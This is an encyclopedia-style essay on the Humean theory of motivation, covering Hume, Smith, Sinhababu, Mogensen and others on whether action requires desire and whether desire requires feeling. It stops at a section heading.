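# Desire, Feeling and the Scope of the Humean Theory of Motivation

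## What the Humean theory claims, and about whom

The Humean theory of motivation is a view in the philosophy of action about what moves people, and perhaps other agents, to act. Its central claim is that nobody acts without a desire. On this view, beliefs can guide an agent towards a goal, but no belief or set of beliefs can supply the goal. The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). Philosophers still disagree about how to state it, whether it is true and which beings it describes. Its opponents, the anti-Humeans, think that a belief, such as a person's belief that she has a duty to keep a promise, can sometimes move her on its own.

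In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora desires tea and makes herself a cup. Humeans explain her action by two states of mind, her desire for tea and her means-end belief that boiling the kettle will get her some. A means-end belief is a belief that doing one thing would bring about another or make it more likely. Nothing Nora knows about kettles would move her to make tea if she didn't desire it, and without the means-end belief she might want tea but not know how to get it. Neil Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) makes the same point by comparing people. Two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if their desires differ, and two people with the same desires may act differently if their beliefs differ.

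Most anti-Humeans can accept this account of Nora. They deny that every action works the way hers does.

### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action and can never oppose passion in directing the will. He used "passion" for a broad class of states that includes desire and aversion, but most interpreters take it to mean "desire" in this argument.

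Hume began by dividing reasoning into two kinds. The first concerns only the relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer, but the total matters to him only because he has debts to pay and a market to go to. The second kind concerns causes and effects. When we expect pain or pleasure from an object, we feel averse or drawn to it, and reasoning extends that feeling to whatever would cause or prevent the object. If we were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us. Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He concluded, in his best-known sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

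Hume also argued that reason cannot contradict anger. Reason deals in truth and falsehood, and anger cannot be true or false because it is not a copy of anything outside itself. Sinhababu thinks this argument is better than Hume's survey of the kinds of reasoning, because an anti-Humean can answer the survey by insisting that Hume left out practical reasoning about what to do. But he does not think the argument is decisive, since reason might affect states that are neither true nor false.

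It is harder to tell whether Hume took desires to be feelings than his slogan suggests. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he listed desire among the impressions that arise immediately from good or evil, from pain or pleasure. Yet he also described "calm" passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, which produce little emotion and which we know more by their effects than by how they feel. He thought people mistake these passions for reason because reason also works quietly. Hume's writing therefore offers some support both for the view that desire involves feeling and for the view that desires are identified by what they make people do.

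### The two theses

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) splits the theory into two theses. The first, the Desire-Belief Theory of Action, is that action requires a desire and requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief. He words it to leave open whether every action requires a belief. Someone who just wants to move her hand now may not need the belief that by moving her hand she will move her hand.

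The second thesis, "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can create a desire, eliminate one or alter its strength only if the premises include a desire. Nora can reason from her desire for tea, and the belief that she has run out, to a desire to go to the shop. If the thesis is right, she could not have reached that desire by reasoning from beliefs alone.

The two theses together close off both routes by which a belief might motivate. The first rules out a belief that produces action without any desire. The second rules out a belief that produces the missing desire by reasoning from other beliefs. In his dissertation Sinhababu writes the result as a formula:

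∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx))

Here Bx means that x is a belief, Cx that x can cause action by itself, and Rx that x can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. The formula means that no belief can cause action in either way.

Not every Humean accepts both theses. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is a standard modern defence of the theory, requires only that a desire and a means-end belief lie behind every action. He allows that an agent can acquire a new desire because she believes she would have it if she were fully rational. Sinhababu objects that reason would then look more like passion's master than its slave. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), Sinhababu restates both theses as stricter "if and only if" claims, so that a person is motivated to do something exactly when she desires some end and believes doing it would make the end more probable.

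The first thesis matters most for the question of minds without feeling. Suppose a being acts but cannot feel anything good or bad. If desires require a capacity for feeling, this being acts without a desire, and the first thesis is false of it. The second thesis still holds, because a being with no desires has none for reasoning to change. If desires do not require this capacity, the being may have desires, and its lack of feeling counts against neither thesis.

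As a counterexample to the second thesis, Sinhababu imagines Angels, who start out with no desires and become motivated whenever they come to believe that some future action would be right. Before then, the thought of acting rightly gives them no pleasure, so he says they had no prior desire to do right. Afterwards, the new state moves them to act and brings the usual pleasures and displeasures, so he counts it as a desire. The Angels violate the second thesis because they reason from a belief to a new desire, but they are consistent with the first because they have both a desire and feelings by the time they act.

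### Two conceptions of desire

"Affect" here means experience that feels good or bad to its subject, such as delight or dread. A *non-affective* conception of desire allows a state to be a desire because of its role in producing action, even if the subject cannot feel anything. An *affective* conception requires a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, with or without a disposition to act.

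According to a common non-affective account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to get her some. Her pleasure at the thought of tea normally accompanies the desire but is not part of it. According to a simple affective account, she desires tea if she is disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that she will have tea, and displeasure in its seeming that she will not. On this account, her trip to the kitchen accompanies the desire but is not part of it.

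Some philosophers think desire requires both motivation and feeling. Sinhababu argues that a desire necessarily motivates action when the agent has a suitable means-end belief, and necessarily causes pleasure when the agent vividly imagines getting what she wants or comes to think it more likely. Mixed accounts like this count as affective, because the two conceptions differ over whether a being that could never feel anything could have a desire. A mixed account implies that it could not, however purposefully it moved.

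On the affective conception, a desire can be present without being felt, because a disposition can exist without showing itself, just as a fragile glass can sit unbroken on a shelf for years. Nora may fill the kettle with no noticeable feeling and still want tea, provided that an empty tea tin would disappoint her. The pleasures involved need not be cheerful either, since Sinhababu counts aversions as desires, and the feelings that belong to an aversion are anxiety and relief.

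People switch between the two conceptions in ordinary speech without saying so. Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, quotes President George H. W. Bush on a compromise with the Democratic leadership: "I didn't want to, but felt I had to, to get this deficit down". Bush did want to compromise in what Mogensen calls the behavioural sense, since he was motivated to do it. He did not want to in what Mogensen calls the attitudinal sense, which he explains by a disposition to positive affect. "He did it, so he wanted to" is therefore true in the behavioural sense but doubtful in the attitudinal one. The remark does not show that Bush acted without any affective desire, since he may well have dreaded a growing deficit and compromised to shrink it.

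### Three ranges of minds

Humeans also differ over whose actions the theory covers. The widest claim concerns every *metaphysically possible* mind, meaning any mind that could have existed, even under other laws of nature. This plausibly includes a mind spread across a galaxy whose parts exchange signals faster than light, since the description contains no contradiction even though such a mind would violate the laws of physics. A narrower claim concerns every *nomologically possible* mind, meaning any mind that could exist under the actual laws of nature. This includes the mind of an intelligent creature on a distant planet with a nervous system quite unlike ours. The narrowest claim concerns what is *psychologically possible for human beings*, meaning what people do and what they could do, given how human minds work. For example, it covers Nora giving up tea for life to win a bet, which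 she could do even if she never will.

Each range lies inside the one before it, so a counterexample to a wider claim may not refute a narrower one. A creature that could exist only under different laws of nature would refute the widest claim but not the other two. A possible extraterrestrial could refute the two wider claims. Only an action that a human being has performed, or at least could perform, would refute the claim about human beings.

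Some Humeans regard the theory as a conceptual truth about action, which commits them to applying it to every possible agent. Sinhababu reads Donald Davidson this way. Davidson explained an action by a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, together with the belief that the action was of that kind, and he never suggested that the account applied only to some agents. Sinhababu himself defends the theory only as an empirical truth about human psychology, and he concedes that we can imagine creatures whose deliberation does not fit it. He reasons that the physical structure of a creature's brain determines which psychological laws govern its mind, and that a different brain might permit kinds of reasoning that ours does not.

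Two conceptions of desire and three ranges of minds give six versions of the claim that action requires desire:

| Whose actions | Non-affective conception | Affective conception |
|---|---|---|
| Every metaphysically possible mind | No possible agent acts without a state whose role is to produce action. | No possible agent acts without a state that involves a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. |
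| Every nomologically possible mind | No agent that the actual laws of nature allow acts without a state whose role is to produce action. | No agent that the actual laws of nature allow acts without a state that involves a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. |
| Human beings | No human being acts, or could act, without a state whose role is to produce action. | No human being acts, or could act, without a state that involves a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. |

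None of the Humean theory's best-known defenders applies an affective version of it to all possible minds. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, observes that Smith and David Lewis do not appeal to an affective conception of desire, while Sinhababu does but limits the theory to human beings.

### Triviality or falsehood

An anti-Humean might say that a woman visits her tiresome uncle purely because she believes she ought to. If "desire" means any mental state that can cause action in combination with a means-end belief, then her belief that she ought to go is itself a desire. The Humean theory is then true of her, as it would be of any agent, but the anti-Humean has conceded only a word. Sinhababu finds versions of this triviality objection in several critics, including G. F. Schueler, Stephen Darwall and T. M. Scanlon. He reports their suspicion that Humeans equivocate, because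 the theory is plausible in the weak sense of "desire" but interesting in a stronger sense in which, the critics say, it is false.

The affective conception supplies a stronger sense. The claim that the woman would not have gone unless some prospect pleased or pained her is substantial, and the anti-Humean may want to deny it. But it is open to counterexamples, which are easy to imagine over a wide enough range of minds. Mogensen describes Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who has no capacity for affect and governs her conduct by reflecting on what is good or right. He concludes that if such an agent is possible, the theory fails when it combines the affective conception with a claim about all possible minds.

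So the version of the theory most likely to hold for every mind may be true because it uses "desire" so broadly, and the more informative version may be false of some minds. Sinhababu keeps the affective conception and restricts the theory to human minds, which he thinks makes little difference to debates about moral judgement. Other Humeans keep the non-affective conception and try to give it more content. They usually add that desires and beliefs are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences", so that having one never entails having the other. With that addition, the woman's belief that she ought to visit her uncle does not count as a desire simply because she went, and the Humean has to argue that some separate state helped to motivate her. Smith's argument for such a state starts from what it is to have a goal.

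## Desire without feeling: the argument that every agent has desires

Smith argues from the idea of a goal to the claim that everyone who acts for a reason has a desire. He first published the argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and developed it in *The Moral Problem*. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the Humean view as pretty standard among philosophers of mind and notes that Smith himself calls it a dogma.

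### From goals to desires

The argument is about *motivating* reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acts, rather than *normative* reasons, which count in favour of acting. In the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) illustrates the difference with a person standing on someone else's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying is his desire to hurt the other person and his belief that standing there hurts them.

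Smith's reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world should fit, rather than a state that should fit the world.
3. Only desires are states that the world should fit.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The argument's first step relies on the definition of a motive in *Reason and Desire* (Smith, 1988) as "a psychological state that embodies the having of a goal". A woman who walks to the station to catch a train has the goal of catching it, and without some goal her walking would have no motive.

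The second and third steps use a contrast called direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but margarine is in his basket, he should change what is in the basket, whereas if the detective has written "butter", the detective should correct his record. Beliefs resemble the detective's record. Smith observes that a mismatch between a belief and the world is a reason to change the belief, while a mismatch between a goal and the world is a reason to change the world. He infers that beliefs are by their nature unsuited to embodying goals.

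The idea that the world should fit somebody's shopping list is only a metaphor. Smith replaced it with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. For any state of affairs p, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person who holds it perceives that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring p about. When Nora opens the tin and finds it empty, she stops believing that she has tea, but she still wants tea and goes to the shop.

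On Smith's account, a desire is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if any disposition to act were a desire, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Smith's account does not imply this, because her stuttering does not depend on any belief about what it will achieve.

### Desires that nobody feels

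These dispositions do not include pleasure or any other feeling, and Smith argues that they don't need to. He allows that some desires may have a characteristic feel, as hunger seems to, but he denies that all desires must. Holton adds that even hunger is a doubtful case. When something distracts a hungry person, it is unclear whether the feeling goes away or she merely fails to notice it, as soldiers can fail to notice wounds in battle. Long-term desires are even harder to match with feelings. A student may want for years to finish her degree, and she goes on wanting it while asleep or absorbed in a film.

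This is a good objection to identifying desires with episodes of feeling. But it doesn't count against accounts such as Galen Strawson's, on which a desire is a disposition to feel, because the sleeping student can keep that disposition too. Holton also thinks Smith considered too few kinds of feeling. People hesitate to ascribe a desire when feeling is missing altogether, as with Warren Quinn's imagined man who switches on every radio he finds and gets no satisfaction.

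### Why the argument covers every possible agent

Smith's premises concern what it is to have a goal, not brains, evolution or the capacity for pleasure. If they are true, they apply to anything that has goals, including Mogensen's Artemis, who cannot feel anything good or bad. Suppose she sets out to rescue a stranger because she judges it right. She is in a state that persists when she sees that the stranger is still in danger, and that disposes her to pull him out. By Smith's definition, she desires to save him. No discovery about how she works could refute the argument, because a being without any such state would have no goal and would not be acting for a reason.

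People may do some things without acting for a reason, and the argument does not cover those actions. Proctor, in *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* (2010), discusses a guest who leaves a party because he thinks the host has insulted him. He leaves because he is upset, and what upset him is in the past. A Humean has to find something he wanted to bring about, such as avoiding a second insult or showing his displeasure. The guest probably did have a goal, even if it was only to be somewhere else. It is harder to find a goal for someone who kicks a chair in a rage. Smith can reply that this person isn't acting for a reason, but then his argument doesn't show that all action requires desire.

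### The triviality objection

A conclusion that no discovery could overturn may be empty. Thomas Nagel gave the most influential version of this objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in a passage that Pigden quotes at length and attacks in *A Niggle at Nagel*. Nagel calls a desire *motivated* if someone arrives at it by deliberating and *unmotivated* if deliberation starts from it. He grants that some desire is present whenever anyone acts intentionally. Suppose a woman exercises because she thinks it will make her happier in old age. For Nagel, we can correctly say that she desires her future happiness, but only because the thought of it moved her to exercise. Her desire is a logically necessary condition of her being moved in this way, but it need not be one of the causes.

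Philippa Foot agreed with Nagel. When a man goes shopping today because he would otherwise be hungry tomorrow, she wrote, his "desire" to avoid hunger indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more". John McDowell (1978) accepted Nagel's reasoning and used it against Foot's view that moral requirements bind only people with suitable desires. When a man acts because he thinks an action will serve his interests, we credit him with a desire for his own happiness. McDowell holds that crediting him with this desire is "simply consequential" on our taking him to act for that reason. On his view, the desire is not "an independent extra component", and the man's belief can motivate him on its own. Jonathan Dancy (1993) went furthest, treating all desires as consequential, including the desire to perform the action itself.

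On Pigden's reconstruction of the argument, "she does X because she believes it will bring about Y" entails "she desires Y", so the second statement means no more than the first. Her desire is therefore nothing beyond her belief and her action, and there is no reason to think it a separate cause. Pigden replies that this could defeat at most one rather silly argument for the Humean theory, and only if our ordinary concept of desire is not causal, which he denies.

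He is right that the inference is weak. If a man has sunburn, it follows that the sun burned him, but the sun is still a cause of his red skin. Likewise, a statement about a desire might follow from a description of an action because the description already implies that the desire was one of the causes. Nagel's argument does work, however, against a Humean who thinks that saying "she did it, so she must have wanted to" explains her action, because this Humean has not yet identified anything in her that helped to produce it.

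Smith does better than this, because he explains what a desire is and how it differs from a belief. But he also concedes a good deal to Nagel. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith argues that Nagel misdescribes his own view when he claims that beliefs can motivate desires. Someone who believes p and that p implies q comes to believe q. Her first two beliefs explain the third, but nobody would call them her motives for believing it. In the same way, a belief about what another person wants might rationally explain a new desire to help without being a motive for that desire. Smith's argument therefore allows a belief to produce a desire without help from an earlier desire, though he does not claim that this ever happens.

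Many anti-Humeans want no more than that. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit complained that Smith had neither highlighted the central issue between the two sides nor provided arguments that would settle it. Sinhababu supplies the missing claim in his second thesis, that reasoning can create a desire only from premises that include one, but Smith's argument about goals does not support that thesis.

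Nagel doubts that the desire is anything beyond the belief and the action. Wayne Davis and G. F. Schueler instead accept that something motivates the agent, but deny that it is always what people ordinarily mean by a desire. Davis (1986) distinguished *volitive* desire, which anyone who intends to do something has, from *appetitive* desire, which involves finding the prospect appealing. Schueler (1995) distinguished desires proper from pro attitudes, which include whatever moves a person to act. In his example, a man goes to a committee meeting on a sunny Friday afternoon, telling himself that he has "absolutely no desire whatsoever" to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who draw this distinction sometimes explain it in terms of pleasure. On this account, a person moved by a desire, unlike one moved only by a judgement of goodness, enjoys its object or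 looks forward to getting it.

Smith knew that "desire" was an awkward word for hopes and wishes, so he borrowed Davidson's term "pro attitude" and restated the theory with it. Holton warns that if anything that gets people to act counts as a pro attitude, the triviality objection applies again. If pro attitudes have distinctive features, Humeans have to show that every action involves a state with those features. Holton suggests intentions as a possible exception. They plausibly motivate, but they feel different from desires, and people can control them in a way they cannot control desires. A Humean can count intentions as pro attitudes, which makes the theory less informative, or argue that some further desire always lies behind them.

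### A dreaded errand

Ben has scraped a neighbour's parked car, and nobody saw him. He believes he ought to own up. He dreads the conversation and puts it off until evening, then walks across the road and rings her bell.

In the motivational sense, Ben wants to own up. His goal persists when he sees that his neighbour doesn't yet know what happened, and if she is out he will come back later or leave a note. This is a real fact about him, since a man who had rung the wrong bell would do neither. But an anti-Humean can accept all of this and still maintain that Ben's conviction gave him the goal without relying on any earlier desire.

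In the affective sense, Ben wants to own up only if he is disposed to feel pleasure or relief at the prospect of having done it, or displeasure at the prospect of keeping quiet. He may well have such a disposition. If he has felt sick all day at the thought of saying nothing, that would be good evidence of a desire. But nobody could infer those feelings merely from the fact that he crossed the road.

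Now consider an argument that uses both senses:

1. Ben crossed the road for a reason, so he had a desire to own up.
2. Anyone who desires something is disposed to feel pleasure or relief at the prospect of it.
3. So Ben was disposed to feel pleasure or relief at the prospect of owning up.

Smith's argument supports the first line if "desire" has its motivational sense, and the second line is true by definition if "desire" has its affective sense. Whichever sense is used, the other line needs separate evidence that the disposition to act never occurs without the disposition to feel. The argument seems to work only because a reader can take "desire" in a different sense in each line.

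Anti-Humeans can make the reverse mistake. Ben might say at the gate that he has no desire to do this. If he means that the prospect doesn't appeal to him, he is probably right, but it doesn't follow that he lacks a desire in Smith's sense.

Alex Gregory argues, in *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, that remarks like Ben's may show even less than this. "I don't want to" can mean that the speaker lacks a desire to do something or that he desires not to do it. A person who says she doesn't want to visit the dentist usually means the second, and she may also want to go for the sake of her teeth. People also leave out desires that are too weak or too obvious to mention. Gregory prefers these explanations to stipulating a wider sense of "desire", which he agrees threatens to make the theory trivial. If they are right, Ben could want to own up and still truthfully say that he doesn't want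 to, but it doesn't follow that he did want to.

Proctor also objects that if Ben's desire to stay at home were stronger than his desire to go, a Humean should expect him to stay. The Humean can answer that the desire to stay merely feels stronger. This is a respectable answer, since Hume allowed for strong passions that cause little disturbance. But a Humean who decides which desire was stronger only by looking at what Ben did is using the trivial sense again.

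### Can one state be both a belief and a desire?

Smith can answer the charge of triviality by pointing out that his theory rules out *besires*, single states that are both beliefs and desires. An example would be a state that is both Ben's belief that he ought to own up and his desire to do so. The summary in *Desire and Motivation*, part of the online philosophy index PhilPapers, names besire theorists as one of the two main camps opposed to the Humean theory. As Holton notes, Smith denies that besires are possible rather than counting them as desires, so he must think that desires have features that set them apart.

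He argues that no state could have both directions of fit, because such a state would have to tend both to disappear and to persist in response to the same perception.

Holton replies that this confuses what the agent believes, on the besire theorist's view, with what she desires. Someone who believes that racism is wrong desires that there be less racism, not that racism be wrong. Learning that racism is widespread is no reason for her to give up the belief, and it may well move her to act. Similarly, when Ben sees that his neighbour is still unaware of the damage, he has no evidence against his belief that he ought to tell her. A single state could, without contradiction, respond in one way to evidence about what he ought to do and in another to evidence about what his neighbour knows.

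A Humean can still argue that beliefs and desires are distinct existences. Suppose nobody answers the door, and Ben wakes the next day exhausted and depressed. He is as certain as ever that he ought to own up, but he has no inclination to go back. If his belief has survived the loss of his motivation, the two cannot have been the same state. McDowell holds that nobody can fully share a virtuous person's view of a situation and see no reason to act as virtue requires, so he could reply that Ben no longer sees the situation as he did the day before. Pigden objects that McDowell illustrates and defends this position but gives no argument for it apart from Nagel's.

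Smith's remaining argument, as Holton reads him, is that by Ockham's razor we should do without besires if admitting them brings no explanatory advantage. This is sensible when choosing between theories of human psychology, but it is much weaker as an argument about every possible mind. We can explain how mammals keep warm without mentioning feathers, but it doesn't follow that no animal could have them. Denying besires does give the Humean theory more content. But unless Humeans can show that besires are incoherent, their claim covers only the creatures they have studied, and other possible minds might still have besires. Denying besires also implies nothing about feeling, since a being without affect could keep its beliefs and desires entirely separate.

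In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory defends the more radical view that a desire is a belief about one's normative reasons. He argues that this view is consistent with the difference in direction of fit, and Holton's point about content suggests how it might be. Ben's desire that his neighbour should know could be his belief that he has a reason to tell her, and her not knowing gives him no ground for abandoning that belief. If Gregory is right, everyone who acts for a reason may have a desire, as Smith concludes, but the desire that moves them is also a belief.

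### How much direction of fit can establish

Smith explains direction of fit in two ways, which can classify the same state differently. In *Reason and Desire* he appeals to what would be a ground for changing a belief or changing the world, while in *The Moral Problem* he appeals to what tends to happen. David Sobel and David Copp (2001) tested the second explanation against people who are stubborn or fickle. One man keeps believing in a perfectly good and all-powerful God although he is aware that the evil in the world is incompatible with such a God, and a basketball fan stops wanting his team to win as soon as it starts losing. On Smith's second explanation, the believer's state resembles a desire and the fan's resembles a belief, but neither classification is plausible.

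The explanation in terms of grounds handles these cases better. The first man has a ground for revising his belief whether or not he does, and the fan has no ground for dropping his desire just because his team is behind. But a claim about what people have grounds to do does not explain what makes them act. For Smith's purposes, a goal has to be a state that helps produce action, so he also needs the explanation in terms of tendencies.

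The word "perception" causes further trouble. If perceiving that not-p is a way of believing it, Smith's definition of belief is circular. If it is only a matter of how things appear, the definition is false, because people often keep their beliefs when appearances contradict them. A stick half under water looks bent, but hardly anyone concludes that it is. Smith offered the definition only as a rough one, and a Humean may be able to repair it. The third step of his argument requires that no belief could have the disposition to pursue a goal, and the objections weaken that claim. They do not refute the idea that having a goal is having a disposition to pursue it.

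Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, challenges this step more directly. She thinks defenders of the Humean theory often assume the Desire-Necessity Claim, her name for the view that desires are necessary for motivation because they have some essential feature, such as world-to-mind direction of fit, that enables them to motivate and that beliefs cannot have. Arruda argues that this claim faces several apparent counterexamples, and that the most natural replies to them amount to denying it. She concludes that it is at least as plausible that desires motivate through features they have only contingently.

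Some desires discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how a Humean could get into this position. A woman might desire never to have been born, or desire that a committee decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Neither desire seems to consist in a disposition to act. If the Humean replies that these are mere wishes, he risks reserving the word "desire" for whatever motivates. If he accepts that they are desires but says that a desire motivates only when its owner thinks she can do something about it, then being a desire is not enough to motivate. He could insist that the disposition is always there, and that only whether it is exercised depends on circumstances. This is more plausible for the desire about the committee than for the desire never to have been born, since it is hard to say what the latter would dispose anyone to do.

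Arruda's conclusion would most weaken the claim about all possible minds. If desires motivate through features they just happen to have, Humeans need a further argument that no belief, in any possible mind, could have those features too.

### Does a disposition to act explain an action?

If Ben's desire is a disposition to do whatever he believes will let his neighbour know about the car, it may seem a poor explanation of why he crossed the road. We learn very little about a man's cough from hearing that he has a tendency to cough. Carolyn Morillo argued that because desires explain actions in a non-trivial way, they must be something independent of action. She identified them with episodes of pleasure, which she took to be releases of dopamine in the brain's reward system.

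Dispositions can explain more than the comparison with coughing suggests. If a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that a light knock was enough. If Ben crossed the road because he wanted his neighbour to know, we learn that he wasn't going over to borrow a ladder, and we can predict that he will leave a note if she is out. The same disposition would lead him to act differently in different circumstances, so citing it tells us more than that he crossed the road.

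The dispositional account still leaves open what caused Ben to walk across the road. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a desire, and believe that an action would satisfy it, yet perform the action for some other reason. The desire and belief explain the action only if they caused it in the right way. Something in Ben must therefore have caused him to cross, and it could have been a conviction, a feeling or a brain state that involves neither.

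Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose belief itself makes her liable to serve that way. She seems to have the disposition that the account requires for a desire, but she has no desire to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by holding that desires are states whose function is to produce action, since a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them. However, an anti-Humean can reply that beliefs about what is good also perform their function when they move people to act. If so, Millikan and Papineau's view does not distinguish those beliefs from desires.

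Smith himself now describes desire in terms of feeling as well as action. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still explains actions by pairs of desires and means-end beliefs, but he refers to the "affective and motivational dispositions constitutive of intrinsic desire", where an intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. He thinks coherence requires these dispositions to go together. Someone who is disposed to be pleased when she imagines p should also be disposed to act in ways that she believes will bring p about. People can be incoherent, so presumably someone can have one disposition without the other. If an intrinsic desire requires both, Artemis has goals but no intrinsic desires, and the step from goals to desires needs a further premise connecting action with feeling.

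## Desire as a disposition to feel

Smith's argument begins with action, as do most philosophical accounts of desire. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desire is essentially a motivational state the main dogma on the subject. A smaller group of philosophers begins with feeling. Their accounts are called affective, a term that also appears in the title of Vadas's *Affective and Non-Affective Desire* (1984). They disagree about what triggers the feelings and whether a desire must also motivate action.

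### Pleased if it happens, disappointed if it doesn't

Galen Strawson defended an affective view of desire in *Mental Reality* (1994), arguing that the "primary linkage" of the notion of desire is to being pleased or contented if something comes about, and unhappy or disappointed if it does not. He also thought that every desire could combine with some belief to dispose its owner to act. But a man who longs for sunshine tomorrow, and knows he can't affect the weather, isn't disposed to do anything about it now. Strawson's imagined Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but are incapable of any behaviour, are never disposed to act on their desires.

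Sinhababu complains that "primary linkage" is unclear. If desire is necessarily connected with both feeling and action, neither connection can be more necessary than the other. Perhaps Strawson's point was about concepts. He believed that a philosopher with no idea of action could still share our concept of desire, but he seems to have thought that one with no idea of feeling could not. Sinhababu sees no such difference. People talked about water before anyone knew it was H2O, and either philosopher could likewise talk about desire without knowing everything essential to it.

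Strawson's wording also needs to be revised. If a friend has quietly refilled Nora's tea tin, Nora has what she wanted, but she won't be pleased until she finds out. If she believes a false report that the tin is full, she will be pleased although it is empty. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* therefore restates the proposal in terms of belief: someone desires that p if she is disposed to be pleased on believing that p, or displeased on believing that not-p. Smithies then rejects this version and defends another. *Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) lists Smithies's paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

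### Feeling and motivation together

Strawson's account lets someone have a desire without any present disposition to act. In a blog post, *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) proposed a stricter analysis with two conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Under the first, someone who desires B, and has in mind the belief that doing A can bring B about, will do A. Readers soon found counterexamples. One reader wanted to be rich and believed that he would be if he killed Sinhababu and took his money, but he had no plans to do it. Sinhababu revised the condition so that the person need only be motivated to do A, and does whatever she is most motivated to do.

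The second condition requires at least one of four connections with feeling:

- She feels some pleasure when B comes to seem more likely.
- She feels some displeasure when B comes to seem less likely.
- She feels some pleasure when she vividly imagines B.
- She feels some displeasure when she vividly imagines something that excludes B.

Another reader described a man who meets the first condition for wanting a glass of water but has only the last of these connections. He feels nothing when his chances of getting water change or when he pictures the water, but it pains him to picture being unable to get any. Sinhababu admitted that it was weird to count this man as wanting water, but he accepted the result. Sinhababu's condition is therefore easy to meet. To show that somebody acts without a desire in this sense, an opponent has to rule out all four connections, and a report that the person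 takes no pleasure in what she is doing doesn't rule out any of them.

Sinhababu also conceded that "desire" may express two concepts, one that covers any state that moves an agent and another that covers only states with a certain affective character. If so, he said, he was analysing the second. His analysis would then be compatible with Smith's conclusion that everyone who acts for a reason has a goal, because the two philosophers would be describing different states.

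In his dissertation, Sinhababu kept both connections as necessary and added others that he thought were contingent. For example, human desires direct attention, so a hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut pie and not the pattern on the linoleum. But he could imagine absent-minded creatures whose attention wandered while they pursued their goals, and he judged that they would still have desires. Later, in *Desire and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Sinhababu (2017) described desire as "a complex cluster of dispositions".

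Dispositions in a cluster need not all manifest at the same time. Sinhababu gives the example of his aversion to being naked in public. When he vividly imagines it, he feels uncomfortable but isn't moved to act. When he gets dressed in the morning, the same aversion moves him, but he feels nothing. A belief about means triggers the motivation, while news or a vivid image triggers the feeling, and on most mornings he has only the belief.

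### How much a desire should please

The 2005 analysis requires only "some" pleasure or displeasure. The principle that Sinhababu later called the Hedonic Aspect also covers how much. Suppose someone desires that E. If E comes to seem more probable to her, her desire causes pleasure "roughly proportional to the desire's strength times the increase in probability". If instead she perceives or imagines E vividly, the pleasure is roughly proportional to the desire's strength times the vividness of the representation. When E comes to seem less probable, or she vividly perceives or imagines not-E, the desire causes displeasure in the same way. In symbols:

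pleasure ≈ k × s × Δp (when the probability changes)

pleasure ≈ k × s × v (when the representation is vivid)

Here s is the strength of the desire, Δp is the change in how probable the person takes E to be, v is vividness, and k is a constant that depends on the units.

Suppose Ana and Tom have applied to rent the same flat. Ana wants it with strength 10 and Tom with strength 4, and each puts the chance of getting it at 0.2. The agent mixes up his files and tells each of them something that raises their estimate to 0.7. If k is 1, Ana's pleasure should be 10 × 0.5 = 5 and Tom's 4 × 0.5 = 2. The table adds further invented cases.

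| Strength of desire | Estimated chance | Strength × change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | 5 |
| 4 | rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | 2 |
| 10 | rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 | falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | −5 |
| 10 | stays at 0.9 | 0 |

Tom wants the flat less than Ana does, but he should enjoy the agent's call more than she would have enjoyed a small improvement in her already good chances. The last row is more important for the Humean theory. If Ana has been confident for weeks and isn't picturing herself in the flat, her strong desire should cause no pleasure. She could spend the afternoon filling in forms for the flat and feel nothing, and this would not be evidence that she had stopped wanting it.

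Nobody can measure the strength of desires or the vividness of images exactly, so the numbers illustrate only an ordering and a rough proportion. The principle also needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on pleasure, such as what Ana would give up for the flat. If we judged how much she wants it by how pleased she is, the claim that the call will please her more than it pleases Tom would not be a prediction. In 2008 Sinhababu said that he had found no rigorously collected results on when people feel pleasure and displeasure while they reason, so the case for the principle then rested largely on familiar examples.

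### Strong desires that people hardly feel

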